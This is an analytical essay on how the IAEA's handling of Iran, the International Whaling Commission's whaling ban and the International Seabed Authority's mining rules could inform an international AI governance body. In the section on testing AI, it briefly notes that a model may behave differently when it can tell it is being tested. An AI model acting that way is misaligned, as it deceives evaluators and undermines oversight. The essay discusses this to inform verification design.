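The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that after the first referral, the Security Council ordered Iran in 2006 to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when Iran refused. The order was binding, but it did not close a plant, and Iran kept enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope uranium-235, which reactors and bombs use).

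In the 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, Iran agreed, among other things, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. By June 2025 it had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to the roughly 90% needed for a bomb.

The negotiators of the 2015 deal had tried to prevent a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) votes against it. Normally this lets a permanent member shield an ally from sanctions. Under the deal's "snapback" clause, however, the old sanctions would return 30 days after a party formally complained of serious non-performance unless the Council voted to keep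 them lifted, so a veto could only help bring them back.

This is the strongest use of a default outcome in any of the cases so far, and it partly worked. Britain, France and Germany invoked the clause in August 2025, and they and the United States say the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China say the Europeans had no legal right to invoke it and, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*, that the Council resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025. A default can remove the need for a vote, but governments still have to apply the result, and Russia and China, two of the most important, refuse to do so.

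The negotiators had not protected the monitoring of sanctions in the same way. In September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the mandate of the experts who track breaches. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the draft (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*). The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, accused Russia of trading arms with Iran, which the experts would have investigated, and said that Washington would help to set up a separate panel (The National, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). The accusation comes from an adversary, but if it is true, the Council's rules allowed Russia to block an investigation into its own arms trade.

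That veto came eight days after the Board reported Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years. In Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works on preventing conflicts, called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block pressure on Iran there. Both countries opposed even a meeting on the subject, but procedural votes cannot be vetoed, so the Council held the meeting on 27 October after a vote of 11 to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to Kayhan, an Iranian newspaper. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's current Director General, used the meeting to urge Iran to grant immediate access. The referral thus let him make his case publicly but gave him no means of making Iran comply.

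### The strikes and the loss of access

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's vote, and the United States joined the twelve-day campaign. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the governments on the Board before its June 2026 vote. According to the Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, he asked whether the agency was again providing "political cover" for attacks.

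The dates do not show that the vote caused the first strikes, since an air campaign of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare. The Board had not authorised force and had no power to do so. But a finding of breach can still make an attack easier to justify, whatever the members who voted for it intended. States that might have to admit inspectors will have noticed that the strikes followed the vote. An AI body would face the same problem if a government could use its finding to justify sabotaging a rival's data centre.

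*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. The Board and the Security Council had been unable to stop those plants. The bombing also caused the agency to lose track of the uranium. Inspectors were at Iranian sites almost daily before the attacks, but Iran then suspended cooperation and has not let them into the bombed sites since.

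Diplomacy nearly restored some access. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* describes how Iran and the agency, with Egypt's help, agreed in September 2025 on steps towards resuming inspections. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, reports that the Board passed another resolution in November demanding information about the uranium, and that Iran formally cancelled the agreement. Iran may have been looking for a reason to leave, but the Board was still less likely to get the information after the resolution than before it.

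A year later, Grossi told the Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, an undamaged power plant. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes his report of 13 November 2026, which lists 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium whose whereabouts the agency cannot verify. He wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. This is different from finding that Iran is making a bomb, though the two are easy to confuse in a political debate.

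Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told the Board in September 2026 that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Iran has also argued that it does not owe full monitoring while it is under threat of attack. The four Western sponsors answer that Grossi has repeatedly found no technical obstacle, and the Board's position is that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. The Board seems to have the stronger legal case. But Iran's fear of further attacks is reasonable after two wars, and inspectors with a legal right to enter a site still cannot do so if Iran refuses.

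The United States has made the inspectors' position harder by offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran complained that the reward could tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi wrote to Tehran promising that inspectors would try to protect confidential information. Inspectors of AI systems would face similar and probably stronger suspicion, because the model weights and training methods they would need to see are very valuable to competitors.

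### Weighing uranium and testing AI

Nuclear inspectors can turn a measurement into an estimate of danger by a short calculation. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount from which someone could make a nuclear bomb. Iran's 440.9 kg, at 60%, contains about 265 kg of uranium-235:

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

This agrees with the agency's estimate, cited in JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*, that the stock would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Governments that disagree about Iran's intentions can accept the figure, and it does not depend on how skillfully testers ask questions, as estimates of an AI system's capabilities can.

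AI evaluators would test what a model can do. Passing a test is good evidence that the model has an ability, but failing is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the model might have passed with better instructions, extra software tools or more computing time. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. There is also no agreed formula for estimating harm from a test score, which contributed to the dispute over Claude Fable 5.

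The IAEA's bookkeeping also fails for AI models, because an inspector who finds the expected weights in the expected place still doesn't know whether there are copies elsewhere. Swabbing surfaces in an empty building won't reveal that a company once ran a model there.

Defenders of the analogy answer that inspectors can start with the physical inputs to training, such as chips and electricity, rather than with the model. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reviews the record of nuclear verification and argues that, with enough preparation, checking an agreement on AI chips could become about as hard as problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. This preparation would include secure ways to check how owners use their chips without exposing commercial secrets, and an early inspection system that governments could strengthen later.

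Critics doubt that control over such inputs would last. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that efforts to stop the spread of AI are hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. The physics of a bomb also stays the same, whereas better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less computing power. A chip limit that was strict when governments agreed on it could therefore be loose a few years later.

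The defenders have the stronger argument on one important task, checking whether a halt is real. An inspector at a large data centre could learn a good deal from its chips and power use about whether a banned training run had stopped, without judging what the model could do. The critics are more convincing on which systems to halt, which has to be decided first. Nothing in the nuclear system shows how to turn test results into a threshold that rival governments would accept, and the agency has never had to set one for an ability.

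The political side of the analogy is weaker than the technical side. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers it recognises, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council, accept inspections on terms they choose. The agency has therefore had the job of stopping other countries from catching up with these five, but never of restraining them. An AI body would have to restrain the leading countries from the start, because the United States and China host most of the leading developers. If its board found a breach in either country and followed the IAEA's procedure, it would refer the case to the Security Council, where the accused state could veto any penalty.

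## The International Whaling Commission and the ban on commercial whaling

No member of the International Whaling Commission has a veto. In 1982 the Commission voted to end commercial whaling even though Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union voted no, and the ban is still in force. But a member can exempt itself from a decision by objecting in time. Most members have no whaling industry, so countries with little at stake have often held the deciding votes, and both sides have tried to recruit them.

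### One vote each, and the right to object

Whaling countries created the Commission to conserve whale stocks and so keep the industry going. Under the *1946 Whaling Convention*, its founding treaty, each member has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, but changing the Schedule needs three quarters. The Schedule is the part of the treaty that sets catch limits and other binding rules.

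After such a change, the Commission's secretary notifies the governments, which have 90 days to object. If any of them does, the others get roughly another 90 days to object too. The change then binds every member except those that objected, which can stay outside it indefinitely without giving a reason. Governments would probably not have agreed to binding majority votes in 1946 without this right to object.

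### The vote of 1982

The United States proposed a ten-year halt to whaling in 1972 and lost by 6 votes to 4, with 4 abstentions, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Whaling to continue*. A proposal to ban sperm-whale hunting came closer in 1980, with 14 votes for, 6 against and 4 abstentions, according to NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt*. The ban had 70% of the votes cast, and if one opponent had changed sides, it would have had exactly the three quarters required. Conservationists burned a replica of the Canadian flag because Canada had voted no despite having no whaling industry to protect.

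In July 1982 the Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to adopt a proposal from the Seychelles to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985–86 season. In the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982), congressional staff attribute the result to the Commission's new members. The number of opponents had hardly changed in ten years, but the Commission had gained 18 members since 1980, and most of them sympathised with the conservationists.

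The motion passed narrowly. The 25 votes in favor were 78% of those cast, but if two of the five abstainers had voted no, the share would have fallen to 25 of 34, or 73.5%, and the motion would have failed. Switzerland abstained because it feared for the Commission's future and doubted that a total ban met the treaty's scientific requirements.

Supporters of the ban had to bargain for their majority. Some governments feared that the whaling countries would all walk out, so the proposal gave the industry three years to wind down. The conservationists also used the catch limits for 1983 to bargain. Earlier in the week they had pushed very low limits through the Technical Committee, which needed only a simple majority. At the full meeting, they abstained and let the whaling countries raise those limits by about 6,000 whales in total. This left the permitted catch only about 2,000 below the existing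 14,000 or so. The conservationists got no promise in return that the whaling countries would not object.

The ban has lasted mainly because of how its drafters worded it. Previously, disagreement could leave a stock with no catch limit. At the 1982 meeting that adopted the ban, two rival limits for minke whales in the northeast Atlantic each fell short of three quarters of the votes, so the stock had no limit for the coming year. The ban reversed this default. According to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* (1982), its secretary's notice to governments, limits are zero "until the Commission decides otherwise". A country that wants to hunt a stock commercially therefore has to win three quarters of the votes. This means that just over a quarter of the votes, which was once enough to block a ban, is now enough to keep it in place.

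### What the scientists had advised

The treaty requires changes to the Schedule to be based on scientific findings. The Commission's Scientific Committee advises on each whale stock separately, and it had not recommended a general ban, as Japan and Norway both pointed out at the 1982 meeting. The Committee offered a figure or a range for many stocks, but its members could not agree on one for others, such as sperm whales in the western North Pacific.

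Supporters of the ban argued, with some justification, that the data were too poor to set safe limits. The whaling countries supplied much of the data, and the Seychelles said that some of these countries had withheld or falsified it. Other scientists could not check the figures behind one of Japan's estimates for sperm whales. Most of the committee concluded that earlier estimates for Peru's Bryde's whales had been two to six times too high. The argument was weaker for minke whales in the Southern Hemisphere, which even the Seychelles said were in no danger of extinction.

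The deal over the 1983 limits is harder to defend. To win a ban that its scientific committee had not recommended, the Commission let Peru and Spain hunt more whales than the scientists thought safe. Most of the committee wanted a limit of zero for Peru's whales, and the Commission allowed 165. The committee had suggested a limit of between 78 and 103 for fin whales off Spain, and the Commission allowed up to 120 in a year.

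In the text of the ban, the Commission promised a full assessment of its effects by 1990, and Holt, in *dealing in whales*, writes that the ban "was never intended to be permanent", although some governments would have liked it to be. The Scientific Committee developed a cautious method for calculating catch limits, and the Commission accepted it in 1994. Even so, the International Whaling Commission (1998) recorded in its annual report that the zero limits remained in place. Many members wanted to agree first on how to inspect whaling ships, but never reached an agreement. Others oppose commercial whaling however many whales there are.

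### Objections, sanctions and catches

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected before the deadline. Brazil, Iceland and South Korea had also voted no but did not object in time, so the ban applied to them. The International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* records that Peru withdrew its objection in July 1983 and Japan in stages in 1987 and 1988. Norway and Russia have never withdrawn theirs, so the ban still does not bind them.

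Peru's withdrawal was another trade, in which the Commission let it keep roughly its existing limit for 1984, according to Dekker's *Whaling nations break ranks as end in sight*. The United States put pressure on Japan. Under American law, a country whose whaling undermined the Commission could lose at least half its fishing allocation in American waters, and the president could block its fish exports. *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations* (Dippel, 2015) quotes the legal scholar David Caron, who concluded that without such sanctions several states, including Iceland, Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union, would have opted out and carried on whaling. The Commission has no comparable penalties. An AI body without such penalties would need help from a state with a large market, and the most likely candidates have AI companies to protect.

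Catches have fallen steeply since 1982. WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) puts Norway's yearly limit at 1,400 minke whales and Japan's 2026 limit at 412, and reports that Icelandic whalers had killed 80 fin whales by mid-October. Norway rarely comes close to its limit, but even if it reached it, the total would be about 1,900, compared with the 14,000 that the Commission allowed in 1982.

The ban was only part of the reason commercial whaling declined. Japan's whale meat consumption has fallen from around 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s to about 5,000 now, and Spain and Chile had decided to close their whaling industries before the vote. But a declining industry can wipe out a small whale stock, and the ban removed that danger for most small stocks.

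### Recruiting the voters

The easiest way to change the Commission's decisions is to change who belongs to it, because each member country has one vote and membership is cheap. The conservationists did this first, and Japan contested the result from the start. During the 1982 meeting, a consultant to the Japan Whaling Association sent St Lucia, a new member, a cable that apparently called two of its delegates "Libyan terrorists". The meeting stopped until St Lucia's prime minister confirmed that the two delegates represented his country.

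St Lucia, Antigua and Barbuda, and St Vincent and the Grenadines then voted for the ban. By the late 1990s all three were voting with Japan almost every time. Joji Morishita, a Japanese fisheries official, was open about the strategy. He told The Christian Science Monitor (*Money, influence and the future of the world's whales*) that Japan could lift the ban only by bringing in new countries or changing its opponents' minds, and that changing minds was very difficult.

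Dippel reports that membership rose from 40 countries in 1991 to 70 in 2006. Landlocked countries joined both sides, with Mongolia and Mali on Japan's side and Luxembourg, Hungary and Slovakia on the anti-whaling side. He describes Britain as the informal leader of the anti-whaling countries and repeats claims that British diplomats persuaded many governments to join, though not in exchange for aid.

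Japan never came near the three-quarters majority it needed to lift the ban, but declarations and many smaller decisions need only a simple majority. In June 2006, at a meeting in St Kitts and Nevis, Japan and its allies won a vote of 33 to 32, with one abstention, for a declaration that the ban was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, but the vote showed that the conservationists had lost the majority they had recruited.

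Japan also proposed secret ballots at every meeting from 2001 to 2006. A secret ballot normally makes it harder to buy votes, because the buyer cannot check how a country voted. Dippel suggests that it might still have helped Japan by protecting friendly governments from criticism at home. OceanCare's *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda* describes a recent poll in Antigua and Barbuda that gives some support to this idea. 64% of respondents opposed commercial whaling, and 68% did not know that their government supported it in the Commission. OceanCare campaigns against whaling and a local conservation trust commissioned the poll, but the second figure is plausible because few people anywhere follow their government's votes on whales.

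In June 2010 the Sunday Times, a British newspaper, published an undercover investigation. Its reporters posed as representatives of a rich conservationist and offered aid to officials from pro-whaling countries if they changed sides. Officials from six countries, including Grenada, Guinea and Kiribati, were willing to discuss the offer, and some linked their governments' votes to Japanese aid. This is good evidence that some votes were for sale, but weaker evidence that Japan had bought them, because the offer came from the reporters.

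The following year members adopted a British proposal requiring governments to pay their dues by bank transfer from a state account. Governments could previously pay in cash, which made it easy for someone else to supply the money. A member that falls behind on its dues can lose its vote, as at the IAEA, so paying a poor country's dues can amount to buying its vote. The reform stops the crudest form of this, but a donor can still give the same government aid worth many times its dues.

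### Whether aid followed votes

Japan denies any link between its aid and the Commission's votes. In The Japan Times' *the price of stalemate* (2007), Morishita says that Japan sends aid to more than 160 countries, many of which oppose whaling. Another Japanese official, Masayuki Komatsu, made the same argument in a statement published in Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002), pointing out that India, which opposed whaling, received 187 times as much Japanese aid as St Vincent and the Grenadines, which supported it. But India had nearly 10,000 times as many people, so St Vincent received about fifty times as much per head.

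That does not prove vote-buying either, because small islands tend to receive a lot of aid per head from donors in general. Miller and Dolsak (2007), in *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy*, studied 26 developing countries from 1999 to 2004 and found an association between Japanese aid and votes for Japan's position. Jonathan Strand and John Tuman studied the same relationship. Dippel criticises both studies for looking only at Japanese aid and only at countries already in the Commission. When he repeated their analyses, the results no longer held once he allowed for lasting differences between recipients, or for one country's figures in different years not being independent.

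Dippel's own study covers aid from Japan, the United States, Britain and France to 148 countries between 1982 and 2006, with voting records from 1991. He counts a country as pro-whaling in a given year if it voted with Japan more than 75% of the time. In simplified form, he estimates:

Aid per head = a × (pro-whaling vote, donor is Japan) + b × (pro-whaling vote, donor is one of the other three) + the usual level for that donor and recipient + other factors

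If Japan rewards votes, *a* should be positive, and if its opponents punish those votes, *b* should be negative. Including donors from both sides helps to rule out innocent explanations. For example, a country might join the Commission because it is becoming more active in world affairs, but then aid from all four donors should rise.

With all of Dippel's controls in place, a pro-whaling vote was associated with about $11 more aid per head each year from Japan and about $8 less, on average, from each of the other donors. Most of the loss came from Britain, and the American change was too small to distinguish from chance. When Dippel followed countries over time, Japanese aid rose by about $9 per head in each of the two years after a country joined Japan's side, then stayed at the higher level. For a country of 100,000 people, slightly smaller than Grenada, the total increase of $18 per head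 is $1.8 million a year.

These results depend heavily on a few Caribbean islands, and some of the results weaken when Dippel measures aid in proportional terms. Aid from the anti-whaling donors had also begun to fall before countries joined Japan's side, so some governments may have turned to Japan because their older donors were giving less. Dippel cannot tell whether Japan approached them first. His finding about Japan is more persuasive because Japanese aid rose only after the votes changed. That timing is consistent with a reward, though not necessarily one agreed in advance.

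Antigua and Barbuda's commissioner, Daven Joseph, has been less defensive than Japan. OceanCare reports that when someone asked him in 2024 about a bargain with Japan, he mentioned more than $200 million in Japanese support over two decades and replied, "Is that wrong?" It is not unusual for a small state to vote with a country that supports it, but a government that votes for this reason will vote the same way whatever the scientists find.

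Interested parties would have even more reason to recruit small states to an AI body with one vote per country. The sums in Dippel's study are trivial for a trillion-dollar company or its host government. Weighted voting would make recruiting small states less valuable, but an interested party could still try to influence the staff and technical experts.

### Leaving and coming back

A member that has missed the deadline for objecting can still leave. Iceland left in 1992 and returned in 2002 with a reservation, a formal statement that it accepted the treaty but not the ban. The other members disagreed about whether to allow this and readmitted Iceland by a one-vote majority. Iceland had promised not to resume commercial whaling before 2006, and it resumed that year. By leaving and rejoining, it got the exemption it had failed to claim in 1982. The deadline therefore does little to hold members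 to a decision unless the others are willing to refuse a country that returns with a reservation.

Japan stayed in the Commission for three decades after giving up its objection to the ban. It hunted under a clause that lets members kill whales for research, and it sold the meat. By 2000 it was killing almost 600 whales a year, according to The Christian Science Monitor. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not comply with the treaty. In 2018 Japan proposed creating a committee on sustainable whaling and lowering the majority needed to change the rules. Members voted the proposal down, according to Gazeta's *Proposta que abria espaço pra liberação da caça de baleias é barrada*, and Japan left in 2019.

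Japan now whales commercially in its own waters, but it has given up the Antarctic hunt, where it could no longer rely on the research clause. Leaving the Commission therefore protected some whales that Japan's membership had not. Japan may also have kept much of its influence. In Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*, environmental groups say that African and Caribbean allies now represent its interests there.

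The Commission has 89 members and meets every other year. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) describes its latest meeting, in Hobart, Australia, in September and October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda and four other states proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling, but Grenada withdrew it on the last day. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic also failed, four votes short of the three-quarters majority it needed. Neither side can now change the rules without the other's support, which favours the ban because it is already in place. Iceland's government plans a bill for the spring of 2027 that could permanently end commercial whaling there without any vote in the Commission.

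### The cost of letting members opt out

The right to object seriously weakened the ban, because governments that objected in time have never had to stop whaling. Norway is the best evidence of this. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and sets its own catch limits, which the International Whaling Commission's *2000 Annual Meeting* (2000) describes as the exercise of a right.

Without the right to object, however, the Commission might have had no ban at all. Several governments hesitated in 1982 because they thought the whaling countries would leave, and the right gave those countries a reason to stay. Later events support this view. Norway and Russia kept their objections and are still members, while Iceland, which never objected, and Japan, which withdrew its objection, both left. These are only four countries, and each had other motives, but on balance the right seems to have saved the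 Commission.

The Commission could tolerate the exemptions because the harm from whaling depends on how many whales are killed. If Norway kills a few hundred minke whales, the ban still protects other stocks. A halt to training dangerous AI systems could fail completely if a single exempt country built one, and the countries most likely to object, the United States and China, are also the most able to build one. The right to object would work better for a decision to withdraw a model from national markets, because each country that complied would still give its own users some protection.

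## The International Seabed Authority and deep-sea mining

The whaling ban has lasted because lifting it takes three quarters of the votes. At the International Seabed Authority, the default favours the mining industry. Once the Authority's expert commission has recommended a mining plan, governments can block it only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of four voting groups. If they do nothing for 60 days, the plan is approved automatically.

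The Authority controls mining on the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026) estimates that this area covers around 54% of the world's oceans. Nobody has mined there commercially yet. Companies mainly want polymetallic nodules, lumps containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese that form on the seabed over millions of years. Collecting them would remove the surface that some animals live on and stir up clouds of sediment, and scientists do not know how far the damage would spread or how long it would last.

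The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, in force since 1994, makes the minerals of the international seabed the "common heritage" of humankind. The Authority therefore has to organise mining, protect the seabed from it and share the profits among states.

### Who decides

All 172 members belong to the Assembly, which sets general policy and the budget. The Council, which has 36 members, decides on individual mining plans. Its seats go to:

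- four large consumers or importers of the metals
- four of the eight states that have invested most in seabed mining
- four major exporters of the same metals from mines on land
- six developing states with special interests, such as islands and landlocked countries
- eighteen states that the Assembly chooses to balance the world's regions

The importers, the investors and the exporters each form a voting group, or "chamber". The developing states in the other two categories form a fourth. Rich countries with regional seats do not belong to any chamber.

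The Council elects the 41 experts on the Legal and Technical Commission, who review applications, supervise the companies and advise on environmental rules. The secretariat, the permanent staff under a secretary-general, prepares the meetings and deals with the companies day to day.

### How two states can approve a mine

Governments wrote the approval rule into a second treaty, which appears in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994). It works as follows:

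1. A company finds a member state to sponsor it and submits a plan with an assessment of the likely environmental damage.
2. The Commission reviews the plan and votes, by simple majority, on whether to recommend it.
3. If the Commission recommends the plan, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority of those voting in each chamber.
4. If the Council makes no decision within the time limit, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

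If the Commission does not recommend a plan, the plan's supporters, rather than its opponents, must win the vote in the Council. Approval takes two thirds of the votes, and a majority in any one chamber can block it.

Suppose the Commission has recommended a plan and all 36 members of the Council vote. Rejecting the plan takes a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes, so under that rule alone 13 states could save it. But rejection also requires a majority in each chamber, so two of the four investors could save the plan, because the other two are only half of their chamber.

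| Votes to reject | Votes to accept | Where the accepting states sit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 2 | Both among the four investors | Approved |
| 33 | 3 | One each among the importers, investors and exporters | Rejected |
| 23 | 13 | Anywhere | Approved |
| No vote within 60 days | | | Approved |

One state is enough if two others in its chamber abstain, since the remaining vote is then split one to one.

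This could matter as soon as 2027, when France, Germany and South Korea will hold three of the investors' four seats. France and Germany want a pause on mining, but if South Korea and the fourth member accepted a plan, the other 34 states could not reject it.

The Commission also needs few votes to issue a recommendation. According to Ocean News' *International Seabed Authority's Legal & Technical Commission Advances Contractor Oversight* (2026), 30 of its members attended its June and July 2026 meeting in person. If only those 30 had voted, 16 votes would have been enough. The fund that helps members from developing countries attend is repeatedly overdrawn, so a shortage of travel money could affect who casts those votes.

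There is a reasonable case for protecting applicants. A company must spend years and a lot of money exploring before it can apply to mine, and few would do so if a hostile majority could refuse them for political reasons. The 1994 treaty was also a concession to industrial countries, which had objected to the original Convention. It guaranteed the United States, as the world's largest economy, a seat among the importers if it joined. Italy, which won one of the importers' seats in July 2026, has agreed to give it up if the United States joins.

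But the rule gives investors much more protection than they need. Requiring an ordinary two-thirds vote to reject would already prevent a narrow majority from refusing a sound plan. In an AI body with the same chambers, the United States and China could keep a system running against the wishes of every other member if the experts had recommended doing so.

### The experts, the staff and the companies

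The Seabed Authority's Council is nearly bound by its Commission's recommendations, whereas the World Health Assembly could freely reject the advice of its smallpox committee. A mining company therefore has more to gain from influencing the Commission's experts, or the staff who work with them, than from winning over governments.

An applicant for a nodule site normally has to offer the Authority two areas of similar value. The Authority allocates one to the applicant and reserves the other for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own planned mining company. The most serious allegation comes from Eric Lipton's 2022 New York Times article *Secret Data, Tiny Islands and a Quest for Treasure on the Ocean Floor*, which reported that the Authority's staff had given mining executives data on some of the most valuable reserved areas and later set those areas aside for the executives'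 company. That company is now The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that explores the seabed through subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga.

The Authority and the company denied acting improperly. They have a partial defence, because a reserved area is of little use to a poor country without a partner to pay for exploring it. But giving one company the information early would have put it ahead of other possible partners, and Lipton supported his account with internal documents and interviews.

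Critics also object that the Commission meets mostly in private. The Authority says this is because the experts handle companies' confidential data. That is a good reason to close discussions of ore grades, but a weak one when the subject is environmental harm. Once governments receive a recommendation, they have only weeks to build a large majority against it, which is hard to do without knowing what the experts disagreed about.

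Michael Lodge, the Authority's secretary-general until the end of 2024, faced accusations of being too close to the mining industry. He had appeared in a promotional video for The Metals Company, then called DeepGreen. In 2023 a German official accused him of abandoning his neutral role by resisting proposals that might slow mining. Lodge denied this. The video was unwise, but it does not show that he changed any decision. The German complaint is more important because it concerned his conduct in the negotiations.

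In August 2024, members voted 79 to 34 to replace Lodge with Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer. Since then the Authority has become more willing to confront companies. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) reports that the Council welcomed the Commission's decision to name contractors whose performance needs attention, and asked for the secretary-general's annual report to include their names. Members are also discussing a policy to protect whistle-blowers.

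In July 2026 the Council negotiated several decisions behind closed doors and adopted them in the last hour of its session without a public debate. It also instructed the secretariat to give the Commission "prompt and transparent communication", which suggests the Commission had not been getting it. The Finance Committee complained of poor transparency about money and staff appointments. Carvalho replied that she had followed the rules and pointed to the auditors' report.

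Mining companies also gained provisional observer status at the 2026 session, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026). The environmental group WWF said this sent the wrong signal while the Authority was investigating some of the companies. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) says companies have put "inappropriate pressure" on the Authority, but gives no example. Observer status is probably less dangerous than private contact, because other delegates can hear what an observer says.

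The companies also supply most of the information the Commission uses to judge environmental risk, by surveying their own sites and sending it the results. The Commission's chair, Sissel Eriksen, reported in July 2026 that some contractors had done excellent science, but that many needed to explain better how their studies would help assess the effects of mining. Many were also spending much less than they had planned, and blamed the lack of mining rules.

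### The two-year rule

The Council must adopt the rules for mining by consensus, so any member can hold them up, and a company cannot simply wait for them. But the Council needs the agreement of very few members to approve a mine.

The negotiators of the 1994 treaty anticipated a deadlock. A state whose company intends to apply for approval of a mining plan can ask for the rules, and the Council then has two years to complete them. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the plan, using the Convention's general principles and any provisional rules.

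Nauru, the Pacific island state now called Naoero, made such a request in June 2021 on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), the local subsidiary of The Metals Company. The deadline passed in July 2023 with no rules adopted. The Council declared that commercial mining should not begin without them and aimed to finish them in 2025, but it missed that date too. Members disagree about whether the treaty obliges them to approve a plan when there are no rules or only to consider it. The treaty's wording favours Nauru, although "consider" would mean little if the Council had to approve the plan.

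They have not had to settle the question because no company has applied to the Authority to mine. At the July 2026 session, Nauru complained that "a process that outlasts its own purpose delivers nothing to no one", while African states were still discussing the standards they wanted in place before the first application.

### The campaign for a pause

By then 46 countries, about 27% of the Authority's members, supported a moratorium or "precautionary pause". They mainly argue that mining could do irreversible damage and that too little is known about the deep sea to set limits on that damage. The International Union for Conservation of Nature assessed molluscs that live only around deep-sea vents and reported that 62% of them are threatened with extinction because of mining's potential effects. Companies want to mine nodule fields before vents, so the figure is better evidence about deep-sea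 mining in general than about the first mines.

Oceans North, a conservation group, cited a model in which seabed mining costs producers on land $1.9 billion in a peak year, far more than the Authority would earn. If that is right, the Authority could not compensate those producers from its own income, let alone share a profit with everyone else.

Nauru answers that the Convention provides no basis for a moratorium and that caution does not justify an indefinite ban. China, Japan and Uganda also want the rules finished. Supporters of seabed mining add that mining on land does harm too, and that countries need the metals for batteries and defence. How much they need is uncertain, and Palau's president, Surangel Whipps, told the Assembly that alternatives were available.

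The two sides disagree most about how much evidence is enough. In 2026, Vanuatu asked the Assembly to consider how members could judge whether the science was adequate. It distinguished the "best available" science from "sufficient" evidence, since the best available study of a poorly known ecosystem may still be too weak to justify a decision. Members did not agree on a test. Without one, a pause could continue with no clear end, like the smallpox research, which has lasted for decades because nobody defined what would complete it.

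Delay helps supporters of a pause for now, because nobody can mine under the Authority while it has no mining rules and no application is pending. But a company could change that at any time by applying. Changing the treaty's defaults would make the pause more secure, but the 46 members that support it are far short of the two thirds the Assembly requires for substantive decisions.

### The American route

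In March 2025, rather than keep waiting for the Authority, The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply for permission to mine under the law of the United States, which has never joined the Convention. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to speed up licences for mining in American and international waters.

The legal basis is a 1980 act that Congress intended as an interim measure while governments negotiated the Convention. On 21 January 2026, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) published a new procedure that lets a company apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together (Legal 500, *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order*, 2026). The Metals Company's subsidiary applied the next day and increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000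 square kilometres. Part of this area overlaps with sites that the Authority has allocated to the company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga.

NOAA had not issued a permit by late November. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) says that a decision on the application is due by mid-December. The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026) shows that this decision is on certification, an earlier stage at which NOAA decides whether the company has the money, the technology and an acceptable plan. The company expects the permit itself before the last quarter of 2027, but it has an interest in sounding confident and had earlier predicted that the process would end by the first quarter of 2027.

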